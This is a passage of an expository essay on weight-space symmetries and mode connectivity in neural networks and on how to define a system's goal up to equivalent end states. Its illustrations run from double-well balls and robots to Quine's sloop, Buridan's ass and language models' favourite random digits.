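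In a small network with one protected input, this system learned changes that altered the selected weights by a median of 12 per cent but almost preserved the output for that input. The same changes had much larger effects on new inputs. The team also tested the system on Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, using a fixed text of 16 tokens. The learned changes disturbed the model's output on this text about 129 times less than random changes of similar size, but they altered the selected weights by a median of only 0.069 per cent.

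Data-dependent symmetries relate different functions that agree on some inputs. If those inputs are the training examples, the resulting networks fit the training data equally well but may behave differently on other inputs. They are therefore different end states.

The same can be true of a symmetry that preserves only the error. The survey by Zhao and colleagues gives the example of a network whose error depends only on how its outputs compare with one another. Rotating all the outputs together leaves the error unchanged but changes the function.

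### One function under many descriptions

Changes to the weights that preserve the function for every input pass the test for redundancy, because any user or program that supplies inputs still gets the same answers. Wang and Wang therefore use the physics term "gauge symmetry" for these changes.

Møller-Nielsen's demand for an account of what equivalent descriptions share is also easy to meet here, because equivalent sets of weights compute the same function. For tanh networks with one hidden layer, Farrugia-Roberts gives a procedure that converts all equivalent sets of weights to the same standard set. It removes spare units, flips signs so that every incoming weight is positive, and sorts the units by incoming weight. All eight versions of the small network become the one with incoming weights of 1 and 0.5, in that order.

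Training therefore has a vast number of possible end points for each function, but these are redundant. The 10^1166 orderings of a layer are not 10^1166 different things that the network could have learned. Separate runs may still learn different functions, which experiments can test.

The choice between equivalent sets of weights can still matter. For example, engineers often round weights to save memory, and some equivalent sets lose more accuracy than others when rounded. *GaugeQuant* (2026) uses the symmetry between value and output weights to find equivalent sets that are better suited to rounding.

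## Do separate training runs reach the same solution?

A random seed determines a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. Two runs with different seeds end with different weights, even if everything else is the same. The two networks may compute nearly the same function with their units in different orders, or they may have learned different functions that make equally few errors. Their weights are unlikely to match exactly even after the best reordering, so researchers usually apply a looser test. They mix the two sets of weights in various proportions and check whether the mixtures still work.

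### The loss barrier

The loss is another name for a network's error on a set of examples. If A and B are the two lists of weights, a mixture of them is

(1 − t)A + tB,

where t can be anything from 0 to 1. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which a mixture's loss exceeds the same mixture of the two networks' own losses. In the square-root program, f plays the part of the loss. It is 0 at both roots and 4 at the point halfway between them, so the barrier is 4. Two networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier between them is close to zero. (A mode here is just a solution with low loss.)

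A barrier can separate two networks that compute the same function. Swapping the two hidden units of the small tanh network leaves its function, 2 tanh(x) − tanh(0.5x + 1), unchanged. But halfway between the original weights and the swapped ones, both units have the same weights, and the network computes tanh(0.75x + 0.5). At x = −1 this gives −0.245 instead of −1.985. Swapping the units back before mixing removes the barrier. A barrier is therefore weak evidence that two networks compute different functions until somebody has tried to align their units.

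### The one-basin conjecture

Jonathan Frankle and colleagues introduced linear mode connectivity in 2020, while studying networks that share the beginning of their training. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024) summarize the results in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*. For ResNet-20, a small image classifier trained on the CIFAR-10 collection of small photographs, copies that separate after the first 3 per cent of training end up connected, but copies that separate earlier have a large barrier between them. For a larger classifier on ImageNet, a much bigger collection with a thousand categories, the threshold is about 20 per cent.

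In 2021 Rahim Entezari and colleagues proposed that differences in the order of the units explain the barriers between independently trained networks. They conjectured that most solutions found by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples at each step, belong to a set of networks whose units can be reordered so that no barrier remains between any two networks. Their early evidence was indirect. They randomly reordered the units of a single trained network and found that the barriers between the resulting copies were about as high as those between independently trained networks. This would be expected if independent networks are roughly shuffled copies of each other, but also if any two badly aligned networks mix equally badly.

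A direct test has to find the right reordering among a vast number of candidates. Ainsworth and colleagues devised three ways to look for it:

- Activation matching runs both networks on the same examples and pairs up units that respond alike. Each layer becomes a standard assignment problem, like giving each of several workers one job, and computers solve these quickly.
- Weight matching pairs up units with similar weights and needs no examples. The layers now depend on one another, because reordering one layer also reorders the inputs of the next. Finding the best overall answer is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. The algorithm therefore improves one layer at a time until nothing changes, which takes seconds or minutes.
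- The third method uses gradient descent to search for a reordering that lowers the loss of the halfway mixture. It gave the best results and was by far the slowest.

All three methods removed the barrier between networks trained to read handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, weight matching left a clear barrier between ResNets of normal width, but the barrier shrank as the networks got wider and eventually reached zero. On ImageNet, the barrier fell by 67 per cent. Ainsworth and colleagues could not connect networks that had only just begun training, so connectivity seems to develop during training. They also constructed a pair of low-loss solutions that no reordering connects. Gradient descent does not normally find such solutions, so the counterexample does not refute the conjecture, but it shows that connectivity depends on how networks are trained as well as how they are built.

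### Pair by pair or all at once

Sharma and colleagues point out that talk of a single basin covers two different claims. Weak connectivity means that any two networks can be connected by reordering one of them, though the reordering may differ from pair to pair. Strong connectivity means that each network can be given one fixed ordering so that every pair is connected.

Suppose we reorder B and C separately to connect each to A. Weak connectivity places no limit on the barrier between the reordered B and the reordered C. Only the strong claim would make the networks resemble the square-root program, whose two basins become one when x and −x count as the same state. Merging three or more networks at once would also require the strong claim.

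They say the experiments up to 2024 supported only weak connectivity. They add that other researchers often misquote the 2021 conjecture as the weak claim, when its formal version implies the strong one under a mild extra assumption. They also offer some first evidence for strong connectivity. When they aligned two networks to an unrelated third, the barrier between the first two also fell, and it fell further in wider networks.

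They also found that a reordering that connects two finished networks connects them at every earlier stage too, provided that both are taken from the same point in training. A reordering worked out from the starting weights did not help connect the finished networks. So the two runs seem to develop in parallel, but the correspondence between their units is hard to recognize until they have trained for some time.

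### Larger symmetries and larger models

Reordering alone works less well for transformers, which also have continuous symmetries. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) trained two small language models from different starting weights. The barrier between them was 4.35 without alignment, 1.58 with the best reorderings they found, and 0.41 when they also rotated the residual stream. For small vision transformers, which classify images, the barriers on CIFAR-10 were 1.69, 0.45 and zero.

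A language model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A barrier of 4.35 therefore means that the worst mixture typically gives the right token about 1/77 of the probability that the original models give it. With a barrier of 0.41, it gives about two-thirds.

Theus and colleagues' method, learned matching, starts from weight matching and then uses gradient descent to adjust the alignment so that mixtures of the two models have a lower loss. The reorderings hardly changed during gradient descent, and almost all the improvement came from small corrections to the rotation.

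Li and Shen extended learned matching to much larger models trained by others. They also used the changes of basis inside each attention head and adjusted both models instead of holding one fixed. Adjusting both made the search easier, although any pair of adjustments is equivalent to some adjustment of one model alone.

| Pair of models | Barrier before alignment | Barrier after alignment |
|---|---|---|
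| ViT-Large (images) | 6.47 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 0.23 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3.74 | 0.18 |
| Two 1.8-billion-weight models trained on different text | 7.50 | 0.55 |
| OLMo-7B | 8.10 | 1.53 |

Before alignment, the halfway mixture of the two ViT-Large models was right 0.1 per cent of the time, no better than guessing among 1,000 categories. After alignment, every mixture tested was right at least 69 per cent of the time, compared with 86 and 83 per cent for the original models. For Pythia-1B, the worst mixture gave the right token a lower probability than the original models did, by a factor of about 100 before alignment and 1.26 afterwards.

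The models in each Pythia pair differ in training data as well as seed. One trained on the Pile, a large collection of English text, and the other on a version with duplicates removed. If anything, this makes the low barriers more impressive. The 1.8-billion-weight models trained on entirely different collections and still reached 0.55.

This makes OLMo-7B harder to explain. The original OLMo-7B models still gave the right token 4.6 times as much probability as their worst mixture did. Size cannot fully explain this, because Pythia-6.9B is nearly as large and reached 0.18 after the same number of search steps. Li and Shen suggest that training data, starting weights or the course of optimization may be responsible, but they did not test these separately.

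Tran and colleagues report more failures from an experiment in which they gave parts of a transformer new random weights, retrained only those parts, and compared the results across three seeds. When they replaced only the first attention layer, the retrained models were connected in every setting, but when they replaced the whole model, they found connectivity only on small datasets. They found none on ImageNet or on any of three large text collections, even after trying many seeds and many orderings of the attention heads.

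They conclude that connectivity is consistent in encoder-only models, which read a whole input at once, but may fail in large decoder-only models, which predict the next token. The ImageNet failure does not fit this division well, because a vision transformer is an encoder. Dataset size seems to explain their results better than model type.

These failures are compatible with Li and Shen's successes. Tran and colleagues aligned their models by comparing weights, without looking at the loss of the mixtures. Li and Shen also tried weight matching, but by itself it left the barrier for Pythia-1B at 4.75, slightly worse than with no alignment, and only learned matching lowered it. So a stronger search might have connected Tran and colleagues' models.

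### What a search for an alignment can show

A failed search is poor evidence that no alignment exists. Sharma and colleagues don't treat their own failures as evidence for or against connectivity, and Ainsworth and colleagues say that the conjecture is practically impossible to disprove for a network of realistic width. Tran and colleagues point out that, without a complete description of a deep transformer's symmetries, a search may leave out the kind of transformation that is needed. Even with a complete description, they add, there is generally no way to certify that a search has found the best alignment. Failures can therefore be misleading. Theus and colleagues, for example, found a barrier of 1.58 between small language models that looked substantial until they allowed rotations.

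Successful searches also need careful interpretation, because learned matching adjusts the alignment to reduce the loss of the mixtures, the same quantity the barrier measures. For Pythia-1B, the rotation of the residual stream has about 2 million adjustable numbers, and the changes of basis between values and outputs have another 8 million. Li and Shen tuned these numbers on about 400 million tokens of Wikipedia text, then measured the barrier on other text from the same collection.

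The two Pythia-1B models each have a perplexity of about 17.7 on the Wikipedia test text, both before and after alignment. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. A mixture with nine parts of one model and one part of the other had a perplexity of 13.0 with alignment and 23.8 without it. The aligned mixture probably did better than either original because the search fitted it to that kind of text as well as aligning the two models.

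The improvement also makes the barrier look lower. The halfway mixture has a perplexity of 22.3, and its loss is 0.23 higher than that of the original models but 0.53 higher than that of the improved mixtures near each end.

On other tasks the merged models did noticeably worse than the originals. Pythia-1B scored 84 per cent on a science test, while the aligned mixture scored 64 per cent and the unaligned one 36 per cent. On a set of easy school science questions, the scores were 57, 37 and 29 per cent. Li and Shen acknowledge this and suggest that a longer search might preserve more of the models' abilities. For now, the alignment clearly recovers a good deal of what the two models have in common, but a barrier measured on one kind of text does not reliably predict how the mixture will do on another.

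### A low barrier between different functions

Li and Shen conclude that large models are "symmetry-related representations" rather than isolated points. Taken literally, this would mean that the two models compute the same function, but a low barrier is not enough evidence for that.

Two solutions can have no loss barrier between them and still compute different functions. Consider a model with two weights whose output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In every training example, the two inputs are equal and the correct output is twice their value. The weights (2, 0) and (0, 2) both fit perfectly, as does every weighted average of them, so the barrier is zero. But for the input (1, 0), which never occurs in training, the first model outputs 2 and the second outputs 0, so no symmetry that preserves the function for every input could turn one into the other.

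Real inputs often have this kind of redundancy, since neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) studies how it affects networks whose units are no longer interchangeable. One way to make units distinct is to fix some of each unit's weights at random values that stay the same in every run. One might then expect each unit to learn the same function every time. If it does, separate runs can be connected without alignment.

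This works only sometimes. A unit that is cut off from one pixel can often estimate that pixel's brightness from the surrounding ones, so it can still do another unit's job, though it may need larger weights. Bürgin and colleagues show that the outcome depends on how much larger. Training tends to favour small weights, so units keep the same jobs from run to run if swapping would require much larger weights, but they may swap if the increase is small. An exact symmetry can thus disappear while an approximate one remains. Like other data-dependent symmetries, the approximate one may not preserve the network's outputs on unfamiliar inputs.

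Width can also lower the barrier between unaligned networks. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) averaged pairs of very wide networks without reordering their units. For ResNet-20 at 32 times its normal width, the loss barrier on CIFAR-10 was 0.09, and the averaged network was 2.7 percentage points less accurate than the originals. Weight matching gave a higher barrier of 0.17. Randomly shuffling the units before averaging did not make the result worse.

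They explain this by tracing signals through the averaged network, whose first layer passes on half of A's signals and half of B's. The second layer also has half of each network's weights, so A's weights also act on B's signals, and B's weights on A's. In a very wide network these cross effects nearly vanish, because each network's weights barely respond to the other's signals. This leaves a quarter of A's result plus a quarter of B's. The next layer leaves an eighth of each, and so on. After eleven layers, the output is the average of the two networks' outputs, shrunk by a factor of about a thousand.

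Shrinking all the outputs equally does not change which answer scores highest, but it makes the network's confidence far too low, which raises the loss. Ito and colleagues therefore rescale the outputs before measuring the barrier. They tested only on small datasets, and the effect disappeared when they weakened weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training.

In this case, the low barrier provides almost no evidence about whether the two networks are alike. The averaged network acts as an ensemble of the two, which can perform well even when they work in different ways. In single-basin conjectures, a low barrier usually counts as a sign that the networks match once their units are aligned, but here the networks were connected with their units in any order.

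*BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) also provides direct evidence that well-aligned networks still differ. The researchers trained 100 copies of a wide ResNet-20 and aligned them in 50 pairs. Mixing 10 per cent of an aligned partner into a network raised its test accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average. The same mixture with an unaligned partner lowered accuracy by 0.07 points, and moving the weights in a random direction made almost no difference. If the partner were simply a reordered copy, successful alignment would make the two sets of weights identical, and mixing them would change nothing. The small gain suggests that each network has learned something the other has not.

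### Equal loss and different predictions

Two models can have the same loss even if they differ on every prediction, because the loss is an average that doesn't depend on which words each model predicts poorly. Suppose a text has two words to predict. One model gives the correct words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the other gives them 0.2 and 0.8. Both have a loss of 0.92.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured this kind of disagreement directly in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*. They used Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million weights, with five seeds for each size, and compared the probabilities the models gave to every possible next token at several thousand places in a text. They measured the differences using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give identical probabilities and grows as the probabilities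 differ more.

For the first 16 steps or so, the models all gave every token about the same probability, so their disagreement hardly changed. From then until about step 256, they rapidly became more similar because they were all learning how common each token is, regardless of context. They then began to use the context and became much less similar until about step 2,000. After that, they slowly became more similar again.

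The loss fell throughout, even while the models were moving apart. They were all getting better at predicting the text, but in different ways.

Larger models came back together faster, while the smallest finished about as far apart as they had started. Models from different seeds agreed well on common words and on grammatical words such as "the" and "of", but less well on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they disagreed more at the end of training than before it began. The trend with size suggests that today's much larger models may agree more closely, but the largest model in this study had only 410 million weights.

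Li and Shen also tested some of these sizes. After alignment, the barrier was 0.18 for models with 160 million weights and 0.37 for models with 410 million. The two studies used different pairs of models, so their results are not exactly comparable. Still, a low barrier is compatible with a lasting disagreement about rare words, because rare words contribute little to an average over a whole text.

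### Equal test scores and different rules

Differences between seeds can also affect which rule a network follows on unfamiliar inputs. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied many copies of BERT, Google's encoder-only language model. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights and were then trained further on a particular task. Copies trained on the same task differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final layer.

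In one task, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. A model can do well on ordinary examples by checking whether the sentences contain the same words. This shortcut fails for "the nurse thanked the driver" and "the driver thanked the nurse", which have the same words but different meanings. A separate test set, HANS, consists of sentence pairs chosen to defeat such shortcuts.

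The copies had similar scores on ordinary examples but very different scores on HANS. They also fell into two groups, with low barriers within each group and high barriers between them, even though Juneja and colleagues measured the loss only on ordinary examples. Models in the smaller group mostly ignored word order. Models in the larger group took account of grammar, though many used a different shortcut and treated a sentence as implying every clause inside it. Someone using that shortcut would conclude from "if the driver slept, the bus stopped" that the driver slept.

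Juneja and colleagues grouped the models using the convexity gap, a stricter measure than the loss barrier. It is the highest barrier on any part of the line between two networks, so it also detects a rise that starts partway along. For Li and Shen's aligned Pythia-1B models, the gap would be at least 0.53, compared with a loss barrier of 0.23. A model's group predicted its HANS score much better than did the sharpness of its minimum, another property that researchers have linked to performance on new data. The same pattern appeared in a second task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing.

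More training did not bring the groups together. Some models near the boundary drifted into the larger group, but models well inside either group moved further in. Each group therefore behaves like a separate basin of attraction, and the seed determines which one a run ends up in.

Juneja and colleagues checked whether the barrier might come from a difference in how the two models order their units. Weight matching left every unit where it was, as one might expect of models that start from the same weights. The researchers accept that some other reordering might remove the barrier, and they did not try the rotations that later proved useful for transformers. These untested alignments matter little to whether the two groups learned the same thing, because an exact alignment never changes what a network computes. Even if one removed the barrier, a model that ignores word order would still ignore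 it, and the two models would still give different answers about the nurse and the driver.

The comparison has one weakness. The two groups' scores on ordinary examples were close, but their distributions differed significantly, so a large enough ordinary test might have told the groups apart without HANS. The groups would still not be equivalent, because the difference between their rules would have a small effect on ordinary examples and a large effect on unusual ones.

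Both groups of runs reach the target set if it consists of all networks that score well on the ordinary examples. If it consists of all networks that can identify who thanked whom, many of the runs in the smaller group miss it.

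## Is a system aiming at one end state or at any of them?

One way to choose between two possible target sets for a system is to disturb it and see what it returns to. A ball in a double well is the simplest system to try this on.

### What a push reveals

The double well has low points at −1 and 1, a hump at 0, and enough friction that a ball in it only ever moves downhill. The ball is resting at −1. If someone pushes it to −0.4, it rolls back to −0.99 in three units of time. If someone pushes it over the hump to 0.3, it rolls to 0.99 in the other well in the same time.

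The left well is therefore a target over a narrow basin, every position to the left of the hump. The two wells together are a target over a wide basin, every position except the exact top of the hump. Both descriptions are true and they don't conflict, because the first is about pushes that stop short of the hump and the second is about pushes of any size. Flint's definition fits both, because it requires the tendency to survive perturbations but doesn't fix their size.

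With more wells, the targets can form several layers. Suppose the low points are at −4, −2, 2 and 4, with humps at −3, 0 and 3. If somebody pushes the ball repeatedly and lets it settle each time, where it can end up depends on the largest push.

| Largest push | Smallest sets that the ball never leaves for good |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 | Each low point separately |
| Between 1 and 2 | −4 with −2, and 2 with 4 |
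| More than 2 | All four low points together |

The ball's motion gives us no reason to prefer one row of this table over another. We can identify the ball's target only after we specify how hard something will push it.

### Two robots

Suppose a robot watches the ball and can carry it over the hump. The robot has a memory cell that holds the word "left" or "right". In one version, the owner wrote "left" in the cell. In the other, the owner asked for the ball to be in either well and stay there, so the robot tossed a coin, got "left" and stored the result. If the left well becomes unusable or the cell goes blank, this second robot tosses the coin again.

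Pushing the ball, however hard, cannot tell these robots apart, because both bring it back to the left. One has to disturb something else.

| Disturbance | Ball alone | Robot told "left" | Robot that picked "left" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push within the left well | Returns to the left | Returns to the left | Returns to the left |
| Push over the hump | Settles on the right | Returns to the left | Returns to the left |
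| Concrete in the left well | Rests on the concrete | Robot clears the well or gives up | Goes to the right |
| Blank memory cell | No cell to blank | Robot waits for an instruction | Robot picks again |

Suppose the second robot had deleted its original instruction after the coin toss and kept only the word "left". It would then be physically the same as the first robot, and the two would respond the same way to any later disturbance. If a goal is whatever a system restores, they would have the same goal despite their different histories. The second robot's target would have changed from either of the wells before the toss to the left one afterwards.

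A system whose cell can be changed from "left" to "right" is what Flint calls retargetable, meaning that a microscopic change can give it a different target set and leave it just as good at optimizing. In an example from *The ground of optimization*, flipping a sign in a robot's code makes the robot work to put a ball at the highest point of a valley instead of the lowest. No microscopic change does this to a ball without a robot. A tree is an intermediate case, because changing the shape of its leaves would require altering the DNA in all its cells at once.

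Both robots with a memory cell are retargetable, but the change matters only to the owner who asked for "left", whose robot is now faulty. The other owner asked for either well, so they still have what they wanted.

### Can any collection of end states be one target?

If two wells can count as one target, it is hard to say which larger sets of end states cannot. If any set can, we could group all the end states a system ever reaches and call that its goal. A gambler, for example, always goes home richer, poorer or even, but ending up in one of those three states is not the gambler's goal.

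Flint's requirement that the target set be small sometimes rules out treating equivalent end states as a single goal. A satellite pushed out of its orbit, for example, stays in a new one. The set of all orbits it could be pushed into is the whole range of states it could have started from, so there is no smaller set for it to move towards.

The requirement works less well for two of Flint's other examples. Flint counts a tree as an optimizing system because it grows back to full size even if someone cuts it off at the base, though its final shape changes. Moving one billiard ball while the others are rolling changes where they all stop. Flint says the billiard balls are not an optimizing system because they don't tend toward any set of configurations despite perturbations.

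In both cases, though, the disturbance changes the particular end state but not the general kind. The billiard balls always come to rest. Sixteen balls have 32 position coordinates and 32 velocity coordinates, if we ignore spin, and all 32 velocities are zero when the balls are still. If the target set is all the states of rest, it therefore takes up none of the volume of the state space. Flint's verdict is right only if we describe the table by positions alone, because the balls can stop almost anywhere and the target set is then about as large as the basin.

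Several commenters on the essay raised related problems. One asked whether a metal bar is an optimizer, since heat spreads through it until the temperature is even. Another noticed that adding dummy variables that the system immediately sets to zero can make any target set look small. A third argued that unless the target set has to be small or simple to describe, one could define it as all the directions in which a disturbed system might fly off. Flint replied that most systems do not move towards any small set. His reply answers the third commenter's objection for the satellite but not for the billiard balls, whose target is both small and easy to describe.

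Another commenter thought the answer depends mainly on whether the target set strikes an observer as a natural class. The worry was that this varies with what the observer has seen before.

### Orbits as natural classes

A symmetry of the dynamics lets us group end states without relying on taste. A European roulette wheel has 37 pockets. If we turn a perfectly made wheel by one pocket before a spin, the ball follows the same path and lands in the neighbouring pocket. Repeated turns can take any pocket to any other, so all 37 form a single orbit. This symmetry doesn't justify grouping only pockets 7 and 22, because a turn that takes 7 to 22 takes 22 to a third pocket.

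This is a good reply to the charge that every grouping is arbitrary, because it shows that "any pocket" is a better candidate for a target than "7 or 22". But it doesn't show that a system treats the members of an orbit as interchangeable, and the landscape with four wells is a counterexample. If it is symmetric about 0, its orbits are −4 with 4 and −2 with 2. Medium-sized pushes instead join −4 to −2, although no symmetry of the landscape relates them.

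The robot told "left" is another counterexample. If we swap left and right everywhere, including in the memory cell, we get a robot that keeps the ball on the right. The two end states are mirror images and form an orbit of the combined system. This shows only that a robot with the opposite instruction would work equally well. The robot told "left" still carries the ball back from the right.

An orbit can also be too small to be the target. A tree's possible shapes are not symmetric versions of one another, so if only orbits could be targets, the tree would have almost as many goals as shapes. Its final shapes do have their size in common. After a cut, the tree restores its size but not its old shape, which is a good reason to describe the target in terms of size.

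By the same reasoning, the billiard table has a target, because the balls come to rest again after a disturbance, though not in the same positions. Stillness is a less interesting target, but it seems better to accept it than to look for a definition that excludes it. A ball in a valley has a target for similar reasons.

The objection is therefore partly right. A system stays in whichever attractor a large enough push takes it to, so disturbing it can never rule out the widest grouping, which treats all its attractors as one target. Every system that settles has this very general target. This does little harm as long as nobody treats it as the system's only target, since narrower targets allow more precise predictions. This test alone is not enough to decide when two descriptions give the same goal.

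### Wanting a sloop

People can have goals of both kinds, and ordinary language often blurs the difference. The philosopher W. V. Quine (1956), in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, pointed out that "I want a sloop", a sloop being a kind of sailing boat, has two meanings. In the relational sense, there is a particular sloop that I want. In the notional sense, any sloop will do, because all I want is "mere relief from slooplessness". Written out more fully, they are:

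- Relational: there is something that is a sloop and that I wish to have.
- Notional: I wish that there were something that is a sloop and that I have.

A man hunting lions in Africa is normally after any lion, but he might be after a particular lion that escaped from a circus. Someone who wishes for a president may have a candidate in mind, or may just want the country to have that form of government. Spanish marks the difference with the form of the verb. When someone is looking for a talking dog, "un perro que habla" means a particular dog, and "un perro que hable" means any dog that talks.

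We could find out which kind of want someone has by selling the sloop they were looking at to somebody else. If the want is notional, they will look for another sloop, but if it is relational, they will make the new owner an offer or go home disappointed. This is the same test as pouring concrete into the left well. Someone who just wanted some sloop or other, and has put down a deposit on one, is like the robot that picked a well. They will insist on getting that boat, but if it sinks they will look for another.

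The philosopher Cohen (2008) remarks that the two written-out versions seem to differ only in the position of "there is", so the ambiguity might lie in the structure of the sentence instead of the verb "want". Quine looked beyond sentence structure because of a problem with belief. In his example, Ralph suspects that a man in a brown hat is a spy, but does not suspect a respectable man he once saw at the beach. Unknown to Ralph, they are the same man, Ortcutt. Whether Ralph believes that Ortcutt is a spy seems to depend on how we describe Ortcutt, but the relational sense needs an answer that holds under any description. Quine therefore analyses relational belief as a separate relation between a believer, a property and a person, and treats wishing in the same way.

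Even an instruction that seems to name a single end state can leave open which one it means. Suppose the robot told "left" keeps the ball in the well by the window. If the robot moves to the other side of the table, that well is on its right. Whether it should now carry the ball across depends on whether "left" meant that particular well or whichever well is on the robot's left.

### Picking without a reason

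Someone who wants a sloop and doesn't care which one still has to buy a particular sloop. Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called this "picking", as opposed to "choosing", in a 1977 paper. Under their definition, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein quotes in *Picking vs. Choosing*, people choose when differences in their preferences determine what they take. When people pick, they have no such differences to guide them.

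In the later essay *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit gives the example of a bowl of identical sweets from which you may take only one. You firmly prefer having any of the sweets to having none, so you want to be in the target set, but you have no preference among its members. People do take a sweet, although Leibniz held that there can be no choice between absolutely indifferent things because a choice needs a reason. Ullmann-Margalit adds that picking need not be trivial. For example, someone in a burning building with two equally close exits must pick one to survive.

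Since reasons don't determine the pick, *The Concept of Picking* attributes it to a causal process unrelated to reasons. Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, looked for signs of such a process in 18 people. In some trials, the participants pressed a key to decide which of two charities should get $1,000. In others, each charity got $500 whichever key they pressed.

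When the decision mattered, people took 2.3 seconds on average, and 91 per cent of their decisions matched ratings they had given the charities earlier. When it didn't matter, they took 1.0 second on average, and 52 per cent matched, which is close to chance. Scalp electrodes detected a slow build-up of electrical activity, called the readiness potential, before these arbitrary key presses, but did not clearly detect one before the decisions that mattered.

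Maoz and colleagues explain this with a model in which random fluctuations in the brain add up until they cross a threshold and trigger a movement. The fluctuations mostly determine arbitrary decisions, while the values of the charities mostly determine decisions that matter. On this account, an arbitrary decision is like a ball near the top of a hump that small kicks send to one side. The evidence is stronger for arbitrary decisions than for those that mattered. The first analysis of whether the build-up was absent from decisions that mattered was inconclusive, and a second, using a different baseline, gave only moderate support for its absence.

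A person can lack a decisive reason to choose one option without being indifferent. *Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* (2025) is about hard cases, in which there are reasons for each option but they don't settle the choice, and picking arbitrarily still seems wrong. Deciding whether to become a concert pianist or a mathematician might be such a case. One test is to improve one option slightly. A penny taped to one of two equally good sweets should settle which to take, but an extra £100 a year for mathematicians would probably not settle the choice of career. *The Act of Choice* also distinguishes such decisions from random picking, because people who cannot judge which option is best often still draw on their abilities in choosing. Two end states can therefore both be acceptable, with neither clearly better, without being equally good.

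### Buridan's ass

In an old puzzle named after the medieval philosopher Jean Buridan, a donkey halfway between two identical bales of hay starves because it has no reason to prefer either one. If the donkey can pick a bale without a reason, it need not starve for lack of a preference. But the computer scientist Leslie Lamport (1984) argues in *Buridan's Principle* that it could still starve, for a reason unrelated to its preferences.

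One bale is at 0 and the other is at 1. A(x) is the donkey's position at some deadline if it starts at x. A donkey that starts at a bale stays there, so A(0) = 0 and A(1) = 1. If the donkey obeys continuous physical laws, a tiny change in where it starts makes only a tiny change in where it is at the deadline. A(x) therefore cannot jump from 0 to 1, so for some range of starting positions the donkey is still between the bales at the deadline. This holds for any deadline, so from some starting positions the donkey would starve before reaching a bale. Lamport concludes that no continuous mechanism can be guaranteed to make an either-or decision within a fixed time based on a continuously varying quantity.

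For the ball in the double well, the range of starting points that miss a deadline can be very small. A ball that starts 0.1 from the top of the hump takes 3.0 units of time to come within 0.1 of a low point. It takes 7.6 units from 0.001 away and 14.5 units from 0.000001 away. With a deadline of 20 units, only starts within about four billionths of the top are too slow. A later deadline shrinks this range but never removes it. The pair of wells can therefore be a target over almost the whole line, except for a gap where the two narrow basins meet.

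A rule such as "if you can't decide, go left" doesn't get round the argument, because the donkey then has to decide whether it can't decide. People also suggest random noise. Lamport accepts that noise would stop anyone from starving the donkey on purpose, because nobody could place it precisely enough. But if the donkey's position is random to begin with, noise is as likely to keep it near the balance point as to move it away.

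Having more options doesn't guarantee that a system will settle on one either. An aeroplane can go round a balloon in any direction, yet Lamport shows that some approaches still end in a collision if the plane cannot stop. Similarly, a ball that starts at rest exactly at the centre of the Mexican hat could roll down in any direction, but it stays there unless something disturbs it.

Failing to settle on one of two acceptable outcomes is most dangerous when there is little time. A driver at a railway crossing may be able either to cross safely or to wait, and can still be hit by the train while hesitating. Computers have the same problem when a signal from outside arrives just as a circuit checks for it. It makes little difference whether the computer responds now or one instruction later, but if 0 volts stands for 0 and 5 volts for 1, the circuit may produce 2.5 volts, which some parts of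 the machine read as 0 and others as 1. Engineers give the circuit longer to settle, since the chance that it still has not settled falls exponentially with time.

Lamport admits that no experiment could prove that a decision has no time limit. In practice, some decisions will take far longer than usual, even when either answer would be fine.

A robot told to take the ball to the left well can avoid getting stuck on a boundary between basins, because a single basin can cover the whole line. A robot whose program chooses a well before the ball arrives can also avoid this, but one that takes the ball to whichever well is nearer cannot. If there is a deadline, aiming at one particular end state can therefore be better, even when any of them would do.

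### Favourite digits

A request for a random digit from 0 to 9 gives a language model no reason to prefer one digit to another. Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, studied how models respond to 15 requests of this kind, including dice rolls and random prime numbers. They used two families of small open models, OLMo 2 and Tulu 3, whose developers have published versions from several stages of training. They began the model's answer in 100 ways, from "Yeet! The number is literally" to "According to my calculations, the number is", and collected 2,000 valid answers for each.

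Before fine-tuning, the most common digit depended on the opening. One opening produced mostly 7s, and another produced 1 most often. After the first stage of fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, all the openings gave nearly the same mixture of digits. This mixture closely matched one that the original model had produced for a particular opening. Later stages mostly concentrated the answers further on the same common choices. For each task, the researchers took the smallest group of options that made up 90 per cent of the matching mixture. After all the training, the share of answers in that group was 43 per cent higher than in the original model for OLMo 2, and 28 per cent higher for Tulu 3.

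Some of the match may come from the method, because the researchers searched 100 mixtures for the one closest to the fine-tuned model's. But a mixture found in one family's original model also predicted where the other family's answers would settle, which suggests that the favourites come partly from habits common in human text. The pattern was less clear for numbers from 1 to 500, where the later stages did not concentrate the answers in the same way. Samanta and colleagues leave open whether the pattern extends to longer, freer writing.

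The ten digits are equivalent in the task but not in the model, because relabelling them would leave the request for a random digit unchanged but would turn a model that outputs 7 most often into one that outputs some other digit most often. Changing the opening words also acts as a push. The original model's most common digit changes, like a ball going over the hump, whereas the fine-tuned model's most common digits stay the same, like a robot that has already picked a well.

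If a model nearly always answers 7 when asked for a digit, whether that is a fault depends on what the person asking wants. A 7 is fine for someone who needs one digit and doesn't care which. But someone who asks a thousand times and wants random digits needs each digit to come up about a hundred times, so the model fails them even though each answer was acceptable on its own.

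## How can a goal be stated up to symmetry, and up to which symmetry?

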